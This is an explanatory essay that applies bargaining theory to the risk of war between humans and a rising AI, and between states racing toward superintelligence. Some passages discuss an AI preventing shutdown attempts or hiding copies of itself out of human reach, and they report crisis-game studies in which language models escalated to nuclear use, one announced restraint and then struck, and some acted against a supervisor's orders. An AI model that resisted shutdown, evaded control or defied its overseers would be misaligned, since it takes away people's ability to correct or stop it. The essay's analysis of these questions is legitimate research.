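With δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.4 and p2 = 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.54 − 0.4 = 0.14. If war reduces B's payoff by 0.15 per period, or 1.5 in total, the right-hand side is 0.015, so B attacks. B's expected payoff is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 from attacking and at most 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 1.5) = 3.25 from waiting.

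When C is above 4, B would rather give up the whole prize than fight later, so waiting is worth only 1 to B. Attacking is worth 6 − C, so it is better only if C is below 5. The formula gives a threshold of 14 instead, because under it A could demand more than the whole prize, which is worth only 10.

If war also reduces A's payoff by 1.5, both sides would be better off with any permanent share for A between 0.25 and 0.55 than with war. But A could demand 0.75 from the second period on, and B knows that no earlier promise would stop it. B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon stresses that B doesn't need to expect an attack or misread A's motives to do so.

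The result depends on who sets the terms. If B made the offers, it would give A just enough to stop A from fighting and would keep the rest. The table shows what each choice is worth to B, with δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.4 and war losses of 1.5 for each side.

| A's later chance of winning | Waiting, if A sets the terms | Waiting, if B sets the terms | Attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
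| 0.6 | 3.25 | 5.95 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.45 | 4.15 | 4.5 |

If A's chance will rise to 0.8, B attacks no matter which side sets the terms. Powell derives a general rule that bargaining must fail if the increase in what the rising side could secure by force is larger than what both sides together would save by not fighting. He shows that first-strike advantages can cause war in the same way, since a side that does not strike first gives the advantage to its rival. An AI that had overtaken everyone else would probably set the terms, so the second column is more relevant to humans facing one.

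The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in ten equal steps, one per period, B would never attack, even with A setting the terms, because A could compensate B for each step out of that period's prize. If the whole rise comes at once, A can't give B enough beforehand to make up for it.

This is why rapid AI progress is so dangerous in these models. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining power as developers use more data and computation, with some abilities appearing suddenly. AI systems that improve their successors could speed up these gains, and Rendall and colleagues think coding agents may already show the early stages of this self-improvement. A period in the model is roughly the time the sides need to renegotiate. For governments that could be months, and an AI's position might change completely in that time.

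A concession can also shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining over whether an AI may improve itself, or whether humans keep an off-switch, and thinks there is no obvious compromise. That seems too pessimistic about self-improvement, which humans could permit in small steps. Powell describes Fearon's result that the two sides never fight over such concessions if a small one changes the balance of power only slightly. An off-switch is harder to give up in small steps, because an AI that can prevent the last shutdown attempt has little reason to fear the earlier ones.

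### When the lead might be permanent

Delaney applies both of Fearon's obstacles to states racing towards superintelligence. Satellites can show roughly how much computing power a rival has, but not which algorithms it runs, and developers may keep their best models secret for longer. He is more worried about commitment. A treaty normally holds because other countries may cut off trade or military cooperation with a state that breaks it. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those penalties, so nobody could hold it to its earlier promises.

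In the model, this means A can take everything from the second period on. The best peace B can get is then worth 1 to it, while attacking is worth 4.5. B may do better to attack even if it isn't sure the advantage is coming. If A's chance of winning would otherwise stay at 0.4 and A sets the terms, the probability of a decisive advantage only has to be above about 14 percent in B's estimate. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a country which alone develops superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance is below 10 percent. In this example, B would do better to attack if it accepted Delaney's estimate, but not if it accepted the reader's.

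But a cost of 1.5 is very low for a war between nuclear powers. If C were 4, the probability would have to be above about 44 percent, and if C were 5 or more, B would never attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and think a state might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon expects nuclear states to remain vulnerable to each other, which is a reason to doubt that the permanent shift would happen at all.

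Secrecy may even discourage a preventive attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to start one. But poor intelligence also makes it harder to agree on terms, so the overall effect of secrecy is unclear.

Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about promises. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. A promise of restraint then only has to reduce their fear enough that they don't attack. If they expect to catch up, it only has to last until they do. But the motives of the government making the promise may change, a possibility Fearon's model leaves out. New leaders may take over, and the current ones may want more once they can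 have it. So even a rival that trusts the present government may have little reason to trust its promises about what the United States will do once it is far more powerful.

Delaney suggests more transparency, though he warns that what a country learned might alarm it more. He also proposes building an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. That could solve the problem if the refusal were reliable and rivals had some way to check it.

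### Costly peace and cheap war

Keeping the peace can be expensive. Powell considers two very patient sides that can deter each other, but only by paying for arms forever. If they spend a fifth of their combined resources on arms in every period, and a war would destroy less than a fifth, at least one of them does better by fighting, because it would no longer have to pay for arms if it won. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". An agreement to spend less would help both sides, but each would have to trust the other to keep it. The cost of permanent defence against a superintelligence could also make war tempting.

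Two sides that can't divide a prize can draw lots for it, as Fearon's Mafia families do. Powell points out that the loser may have no reason to honour the draw, so he treats an indivisible prize as another commitment problem. He compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

A strong taste for risk has a similar effect. Suppose each side values a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. If A would win a war with probability p = 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.15, A will not accept a share below about 0.67 and B will not accept one below 0.5, so no division works. A lottery for the whole prize with the same odds would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.45 and 0.25 for war. A player that likes risk can therefore still make peace if it can rely on the lottery.

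Spite is more troublesome because it reduces the loss each side sees in war. If each side values harm to the other half as much as an equal gain for itself, the bargaining range in this example shrinks from 0.45–0.75 to 0.55–0.65. If each side values the two equally, the range disappears. Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival forever than accept less than their preferred settlement. He thinks an AI is unlikely to feel that it would lose nothing by war. But milder versions of these preferences still make the other obstacles more dangerous, and training could produce them by accident. If developers select the systems that score best relative to others, a system can succeed by lowering its opponents' scores as well as by raising its own.

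### When the two sides misjudge each other's choices

Apart from problems with what the sides know, want or can promise, Clifton identifies miscoordination as an obstacle to peace. Rational agents may fail to reach an available peace because they choose incompatible ways of getting to it. In his main example, two sides commit to incompatible demands.

Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1, and war is worth 0.35 to each. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit to demanding 0.6 or stay flexible. Two flexible sides split the prize equally. A flexible side facing a committed one accepts 0.4, and two committed sides fight. If y is the probability that the other side stays flexible, commitment is worth 0.6y + 0.35(1 − y) and flexibility is worth 0.5y + 0.4(1 − y). Commitment is better if y is above one third. Both sides could reasonably believe that it is,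 commit, and end up at war. A greater ability to make binding commitments would not help them, because they fight when both commitments are binding.

Goldstein is concerned with coordination after a war has begun. Both sides may prefer a limited war to a total one, but each will want to limit its attacks only if it expects the other to do the same. He uses this assurance game:

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
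|---|---|---|
| **A fights a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **A fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Humans often solve such games with focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. If you ask several people to name the same positive number without talking, many will choose 1. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought that coastlines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons help limit wars in the same way. Focal points work best when both sides have something comparable to protect. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its datacentres might be inside human cities, so a mutual promise to spare civilians would offer it very little.

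Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry, for example by giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster. His argument better explains how a war could escalate than how one would start. Fearon finds it farfetched that two states would fail to agree on peace if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk. Humans and an AI could talk too, unless an attack had already cut off communication.

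### Whether AI systems could do better

Advanced AI systems might overcome private information and commitment problems more easily than people do. Clifton imagines an AI copying itself and letting a rival inspect the copies until the rival is satisfied about what the AI has committed to. Two AIs could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If methods like these worked, a rising AI could bind its future self, which A cannot do in Fearon's model.

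Clifton gives several reasons for doubt. Designing a more transparent successor could take time, and an AI that stopped to do it might fall behind its rivals. Early systems could also learn to start destructive conflicts before they learned to inspect each other or redesign themselves, and would then be little better than humans at making promises. Finally, a very complex system's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation. Even then, the rival might not be able to confirm that the information it had been given was true.

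The first two doubts are about a transition that might be short, but even a short transition is enough time for a war. The third, the computational limit, could last, but it is the most speculative, and systems could perhaps avoid it by agreeing to make the relevant parts of themselves simpler. None of this helps much if one side is human, because people who couldn't understand a copy of the AI would learn little from inspecting it, and they have no comparable copy of themselves to offer.

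Partial improvements in players' ability to make credible commitments could even make matters worse. Clifton warns that players may also use this ability to commit to carrying out more threats, and the losses could outweigh the gains from more reliable promises.

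## How a first-strike advantage destroys peace, and what a no-first-strike arrangement must change

Even if two sides have no secrets from each other and neither is growing stronger, peace can fail when whoever attacks first is much more likely to win. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

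### The condition for peace

In the basic bargaining model, A has the same chance of winning whichever side strikes first. Suppose instead that A wins with probability p_F if it strikes first and with a lower probability, p_S, if B does. The first-strike advantage is then p_F − p_S, and it is the same for both sides.

Striking first is worth p_F − c_A to A, so A will accept a share x only if x is at least that large. If B strikes first, B wins with probability 1 − p_S, so attacking is worth 1 − p_S − c_B to B. B will therefore keep the peace only if 1 − x is at least 1 − p_S − c_B, which is the same as x being at most p_S + c_B. A peaceful division has to meet both limits:

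p_F − c_A ≤ x ≤ p_S + c_B.

Some value of x can do so only if

p_F − p_S ≤ c_A + c_B.

Peace is therefore possible only if the first-strike advantage is no larger than the combined costs of war. Suppose A's chance of winning is p_F = 0.7 if it strikes first and p_S = 0.3 if B does, and war costs each side 0.15. A won't accept a share below 0.55, and B won't let A have more than 0.45. The first-strike advantage is 0.4 and the combined costs are only 0.3, so at least one side will want to attack under any division.

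Both sides would still prefer some deals to war. If they split the prize equally, each gets 0.5. If they attack at the same moment with even chances of winning, each gets only 0.35. But a side that attacks alone gets 0.55 and leaves its victim with 0.15:

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.55 |
| **A attacks** | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.35 |

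Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A more valuable prize makes the condition for peace harder to meet. If the prize were ten times as valuable and war did the same damage, the damage to each side would again fall to 0.015 of the prize's value, and any first-strike advantage above 0.03 would rule out peace. An AI that expected the winner to control the long-run future might then attack even if striking first rather than second raised its chance of winning only from 48 to 52 percent.

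Fearon separates a first-strike advantage from two other advantages that people often confuse with it. The first is that attacking may take fewer resources than defending, which narrows the bargaining range but never closes it. The second is that new weapons may make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, which can make war less attractive to a side that cares most about surviving. A cyberattack on a rival's datacentres might have all three effects, so the common claim that AI favours the attacker is not enough to show whether peace is possible.

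Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out peace by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. The advantage became a concern only late in the crisis, and leaders weighed it against the political damage of being the aggressor. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range, which makes other obstacles to peace worse. For example, with p_F at 0.6 and p_S at 0.4, peace is possible for shares between 0.45 and 0.55, but the range disappears if each side overestimates its chances by more than five percentage points.

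The comparison with 1914 is less reassuring for AI, because a new model could create a large first-strike advantage within months, and the rivals would have no history of staying at peace despite it.

### How fear of an attack can cause one

Each side acts on its own estimate of what a first strike would achieve. If both believe that striking first gives them a 0.7 chance of winning, the result is the same as in the worked example, even if going first actually makes no difference. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* applies this to an AI that might take over the world. Anyone who thinks a rival will soon be able to take over the world has reason to destroy it first, even if no such AI can be built. That motive is preventive, because it comes from the rival's growing strength, but a first-strike advantage would make it more urgent.

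Fear of attack can also build between two sides that would both rather keep the peace. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A may attack because it thinks B might. Knowing this, B has more reason to attack, which gives A more to fear. The underlying game is an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace if it expects the other to keep the peace.

A simple calculation shows when small doubts can grow into large ones. Suppose each side sees a 5 percent chance that the other will attack no matter what, and neither knows how nervous the other is. If every extra percentage point of fear makes an attack half a point more likely, the total chance of an attack is

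5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 percent.

If each extra point of fear adds 0.9 points instead, the total is 50 percent. If it adds one point or more, fear keeps growing until both sides attack. The same initial doubt can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on how close the two sides already are to attacking.

Fearon notes that Powell disputes Schelling's idea, arguing that rational adversaries would not get into such a spiral. The earlier assurance game supports Powell if both sides know the payoffs, because a 5 percent doubt is far below the 50 percent needed to make attacking worthwhile. Fearon's point that rivals could talk also applies here.

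AI could weaken both objections, because rivals may struggle to judge each other's payoffs and may have little time to talk. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes strategic stability as a situation in which two sides that want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. He lists machine errors and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the possible threats to it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. If he had trusted the machine over his own judgment, the alarm could easily have led to nuclear war.

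### Three ways to make peace possible again

A no-first-strike arrangement can lower the gain from striking first, protect each side's ability to retaliate, or make an attacker forfeit a bond. The table applies each option to the worked example, and its cost column shows what each side would lose by attacking.

| Change | p_F | p_S | Cost to each attacker | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
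| None | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 | None |
| Striking first helps less | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Retaliation does 0.1 more damage | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| An attacker is certain to forfeit 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Defending is better than attacking | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Opening the range doesn't guarantee peace. If an attacker is certain to forfeit 0.1, attacking a peaceful rival is worth 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 from an equal split. But if the rival attacks, keeping the peace is worth 0.15 and attacking is worth 0.25. The forfeit has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side keeps the peace only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. A forfeit of more than 0.2 would make peace the better choice whatever the other side did, so a large enough bond might remove the need for that trust.

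An attacker might not be certain to lose its bond, because if it won the war it could take the bond back. If attackers forfeited the bond only when they lost, they would forfeit it 30 percent of the time, and a bond of 0.1 would add only 0.03 to the cost of attacking. The two sides' costs would then total 0.36, still less than the first-strike advantage of 0.4, so no peaceful division would exist. Each side would need to put up about 0.17 to make even one division possible, unless the bonds were held where a winner couldn't reach them.

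Retaliation works best if the victim can hit back however badly the first strike damages it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* distinguishes between building nuclear weapons and using them. When both sides can safely retaliate and neither can safely strike first, using the weapons is an assurance game, in which both sides do best if neither attacks. Horowitz suggests that states confident they can retaliate also have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems, such as letting machines escalate faster than people can intervene. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled attacks, whatever course the technology takes.

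Protecting only one side also changes the terms of peace. If the AI could store copies of itself where humans couldn't find them, it might win half the time even when humans struck first. With p_F still at 0.7 and p_S now at 0.5, peace becomes possible, but only if the AI gets between 0.55 and 0.65. If humans instead protected their power grids and communications so that the AI's first strike succeeded only half the time, the range would be 0.35 to 0.45. If humans let the AI keep hidden copies, they would also give up much of their ability to shut it down. Both are good reasons for humans to start by protecting themselves.

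The stronger side may gain by giving up some of its power. Fearon notes that a rising state can have this incentive if it would otherwise provoke an attack. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI could hand over some of its computing power, though this would help only if it couldn't quickly get more.

### The US–China race as a game

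Two models from RAND, an American research institute, test whether the United States and China already have reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium both countries sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. All three additions make the competition worse.

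Repeated interaction usually makes cooperation easier, but not if a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate. Root's last model adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, including misuse, proliferation and AI systems that don't do what their developers want. These risks could give the countries reason to cooperate on limiting the spread of the technology.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result with a simpler choice. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less effort on reducing risks. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one finishes first. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of going faster, the countries are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation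 becomes more stable.

An example shows why both outcomes remain possible. Suppose A is 10 and B is 2, a country that accelerates alone is certain to be first, and two countries moving at the same pace have even chances. If either or both accelerate, each country's payoff falls by D. Each then expects 6 if neither accelerates and 6 − D if both do. A country that accelerates alone gets 10 − D and leaves the other with 2 − D.

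At D = 3, accelerating alone is worth 7, more than the 6 each country gets if both hold back, so both accelerate. At D = 5, accelerating alone is worth only 5, so neither country wants to go first. But if one has already accelerated, the other gets 1 by following and −3 by holding back, so it follows. Shared danger can therefore turn the race into an assurance game, just as a bond can, but the countries would still need evidence about each other's behaviour.

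These models don't estimate how likely war is. Their results depend on how much danger leaders see in the technology, and leaders who see little will keep racing even if the real danger is enormous. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the risks in the same way. That is optimistic, because convincing a rival of the danger may be the hardest part of getting it to slow down.

### What counts as a strike, and who did it

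A missile attack on a datacentre is clearly a strike, but many hostile acts against an AI project would be harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues describe, for example, covert sabotage that degrades a training run, which the victim might mistake for an ordinary fault. A single intrusion could be espionage, sabotage or the start of a much larger attack, and the victim may have to decide which before the intruder has done any damage.

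Stealing a model's weights disables nothing, so it isn't a first strike in itself. But a stolen copy could help the thief catch up, or let it search for the model's weaknesses in private before attacking. An arrangement could treat theft as a separate violation with a smaller penalty, because a thief that had already lost its whole bond would have less reason to hold back from an attack.

A complete ban on sabotage would also conflict with the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because rivals could no longer threaten to sabotage a bid for dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat isn't credible, since neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. If so, they would lose little by giving it up. But if the threat is credible, the ban would mainly protect whichever side was ahead, and the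 other side might refuse to sign without something in return, such as a limit on how far the leader could advance.

Uncertainty about who carried out an attack weakens any penalty. In the worked example, if victims can identify an attacker only half the time, an attacker forfeits an average of 0.05 from a bond of 0.1, and the range of peaceful divisions shrinks to a single point at 0.5. If an unidentified attacker also escapes retaliation, the expected loss from attacking falls further and no peaceful division is left. Relaxing the standard of proof would catch more attackers but also penalise more innocent parties. It might also tempt a third party to fake an attack so that its two rivals would fight each other.

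Accidents raise a similar problem, because an AI system could take hostile action that its owner never ordered. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, under which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. A state could use this channel to explain an accident, but its rival would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also claim it was an accident.

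### Nuclear no-first-use pledges

Nuclear powers have already made promises much like a no-first-strike arrangement. After its first nuclear test in October 1964, China declared that it would never, under any circumstances, use nuclear weapons first. It also promises never to use or threaten to use them against states without nuclear weapons. The no-first-use pledge doesn't cover conventional attacks or cyberattacks.

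Rivals doubt the pledge partly because China could abandon it in a crisis without any visible preparation. American officials have also questioned whether it would hold if a conventional attack threatened China's nuclear forces. China's recent build-up has added to the doubt. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads by mid-2024, roughly three times its estimate for 2020, and China has built hundreds of new missile silos. The new warheads and silos could be part of a force meant to survive an attack and retaliate, but they would also give China more options for striking first.

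The Soviet Union's record gives rivals another reason for suspicion. It pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, but Warsaw Pact war plans revealed after the Cold War included early nuclear strikes. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

Physical measures could make such a pledge easier to check. A state could store its warheads away from its missiles, as China long did with most of its force, and let inspectors put seals and cameras on the storage sites. Moving the warheads would take time and might warn the other side. A state could also limit the number of missiles accurate enough to destroy an opponent's silos. Both steps would lower p_F by making a surprise attack slower or less effective.

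However, some of these measures also make retaliation harder. Warheads in a few known depots are easier to destroy than warheads on hidden submarines, so separate storage could give the other side more reason to strike first. A good arrangement would have to slow a first strike without making the forces needed for retaliation more vulnerable.

This would be harder with AI than with missiles. Inspectors can count warheads and check that they are in storage, but the same AI system might both do research and attack a power grid. Cutting it off from outside networks would be the closest equivalent to separate storage, but would also stop much of its useful work. An AI may also need very little visible preparation for a cyberattack, so there might be no warning sign like a truck leaving a warhead depot.

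### Language models in crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how AI systems behave in simulated crises by having three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

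At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning a large strike on the enemy's homeland. The results for each model, as a share of its games, were:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
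|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes accidents. Payne's program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and revealed the accident only to that player. Twice, an accident turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

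No model made a concession, although eight of the options allowed one. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2's results are the most relevant to a no-first-strike promise, because its long record of restraint did not reliably predict what it would do when it was about to lose. In games without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents believed it, took advantage of it and won every time. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won three-quarters of the time. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened.

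The games may exaggerate how readily the models would fight in other settings. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. Each game produced a winner, so the players could not end it by agreeing to share the prize. Some prompts also told a player that its opportunity might not come again. These conditions encourage attack much as a large first-strike advantage does.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model,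 and nuclear use itself in fewer than 2 percent.

These figures are closer to Payne's than they look, because his games gave players many chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game involved about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. That is about half of Payne's 95 percent. The pressure to win and the way each side's moves affected the other probably explain much of the rest.

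The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. In a smaller test with open-ended answers, a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its no-first-use policy. Yet in the main test models chose nuclear options for China nearly as often as for Britain, which has no such policy, so the pledge doesn't seem to have made their choices for China especially restrained.

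In the smaller test, 14 of the 24 responses about arms control rejected the choice between cooperating and refusing, and proposed conditional cooperation instead. A no-first-strike arrangement needs this kind of cooperation, but it works only if each side can tell whether the other has met the conditions.

Earlier experiments also found unpredictable escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested five models. All escalated to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual training to follow human preferences, explained one full nuclear attack by writing, "I just want to have peace in the world." *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models. Some models launched nuclear strikes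 against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

None of this is strong evidence about whether a superintelligence would attack. The models were playing national leaders in fictional crises, and Payne suggests that their treatment of tactical weapons may come from Cold War writing. A superintelligence with its own goals would have different reasons to fight or hold back, and might calculate the consequences far better than these models. The models are also all older than today's leading systems.

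The experiments are more useful as evidence of the limits of testing. A rival could watch an AI behave peacefully in thousands of simulations and still not know what it would do under a deadline, or even if someone asked it the same question again. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

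### From sketches to a working protocol

Proposals for preventing a first strike involving AI are still preliminary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Horowitz's incidents agreement would help states talk about accidents. The Foresight Institute wants many AI systems to hold each other in check, as the branches of government do under the US Constitution, so that none can expect to take over. It also suggests letting evaluators confirm that a model meets agreed standards without learning how the model works.

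Two AI systems could not adopt any of these as a protocol as it stands. They would need an exact list of forbidden acts, a way to check compliance, a rule for deciding who had broken the promise, and a penalty that still applied even if the attacker was winning. They would also need to agree on what happens when one system replaces itself with a new version, since a promise that bound only the old version would offer little protection.

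A successful first strike might leave nobody able to enforce a penalty, so the most useful evidence would come before an attack, either from signs of preparation or from the AI itself. A rival could in principle examine an AI's code and weights, which it can't do with a human leader's mind.

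## Making a promise credible by letting others read the code

In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what would change if rivals could read each other's decision-making programs. Later researchers have built on his idea.

### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's setting, each player hands over a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by handing over a different one.

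Take the earlier first-strike example, in which mutual peace is worth 0.5 to each side and mutual attack 0.35, while a lone attacker gets 0.55 and its victim 0.15. Now suppose that both sides hand over this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the peace. Otherwise, attack.*

The programs match, so each side gets 0.5. If B hands over anything else, A's program attacks, and B can get no more than 0.35. B can still choose war, but it can no longer attack a peaceful rival. This works only if neither side can act before both programs have read each other, because a side that can strike earlier is still playing the original game.

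The program is also brittle. Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that a rewritten program will fail the comparison even if it behaves in exactly the same way, so two peaceful programs would go to war if one contained an extra space. Readable code also doesn't rule out war between programs that work perfectly. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show that any equilibrium in which the players choose fixed actions remains an equilibrium when they submit programs instead, so two programs that always attack are still in equilibrium.

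### Programs that search for a proof

A better program would examine what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It could keep the peace if it finds a proof that the other program will keep the peace with it, and attack otherwise. Researchers call versions of this program FairBot or DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches only proofs up to a certain length, so the search always ends. If its rules of proof never prove anything false, no program can exploit it, because it keeps the peace only with programs that will do the same.

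When the program meets a copy of itself, the two make peace, even though each keeps the peace only if it can prove that the other will. This condition seems to lead to an endless regress and then to war, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem prevents that. By this theorem, a system that can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.

Let P be the statement "these two programs keep the peace". If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and keep the peace, which makes P true. This reasoning can be formalized in the proof system, so the system can prove that if P has a short enough proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself. Both programs will find this proof and keep the peace if they can search through long enough proofs.

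Researchers at MIRI proved that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, whereas identical-text programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, describe the result in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A program does much worse if it keeps the peace unless it can prove that its rival will attack. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question by showing that DupocBot always attacks this trusting program, while the trusting program always keeps the peace. Swapping "attack" and "keep the peace" throughout one program produces the other, and the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. Since DupocBot never keeps the peace with an attacker, it must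 be the one that attacks. The researchers checked the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

Promising peace unconditionally is dangerous too. MIRI also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with programs like FairBot but takes advantage of some that cooperate no matter what, which would gain it 0.05 in the worked example. A promise not to strike first can therefore invite an attack even if the rival believes it completely, unless the promise allows retaliation.

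These proofs work for short programs written for the purpose, but Glass calls formal verification of a general program written by an adversary "hopeless in practice". Each program could instead run the other and copy its choice. Two programs that did this would simulate each other forever, so Caspar Oesterheld adds a small chance, say 2 percent, that the program keeps the peace without running anything. The chain of simulations then ends after an average of 50 steps, and two such programs always keep the peace. A program that always attacks would face a peaceful rival only 2 percent of the time, so it would get 0.354 on average, compared with 0.5 from peace.

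### Revealing secrets only to a program that can't exploit them

So far, we have assumed that both sides know what they stand to gain or lose. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to rivals with secrets. In its example, one country offers another a share of some territory. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong and which of two places is its weak point. A sneak attack on the weak point would benefit the first country, but an attack on the wrong place would do it more harm than a successful attack could do it good, so it won't attack without knowing which place is weak.

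Inspectors could confirm that the second country's army is strong, but they would also find its weak point, so the country refuses inspection. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and the second country fights if its army is in fact strong. Strong countries usually have an incentive to prove their strength, but here the proof would expose them to attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that a program reveal its secrets only to another program that is bound not to exploit them. If both sides submit the agreed program, the programs reveal everything and carry out the agreed division. If one side submits a different program, the other side's program reveals nothing and punishes it. It withholds its secrets because the punishment may work only while the cheat remains uncertain about them.

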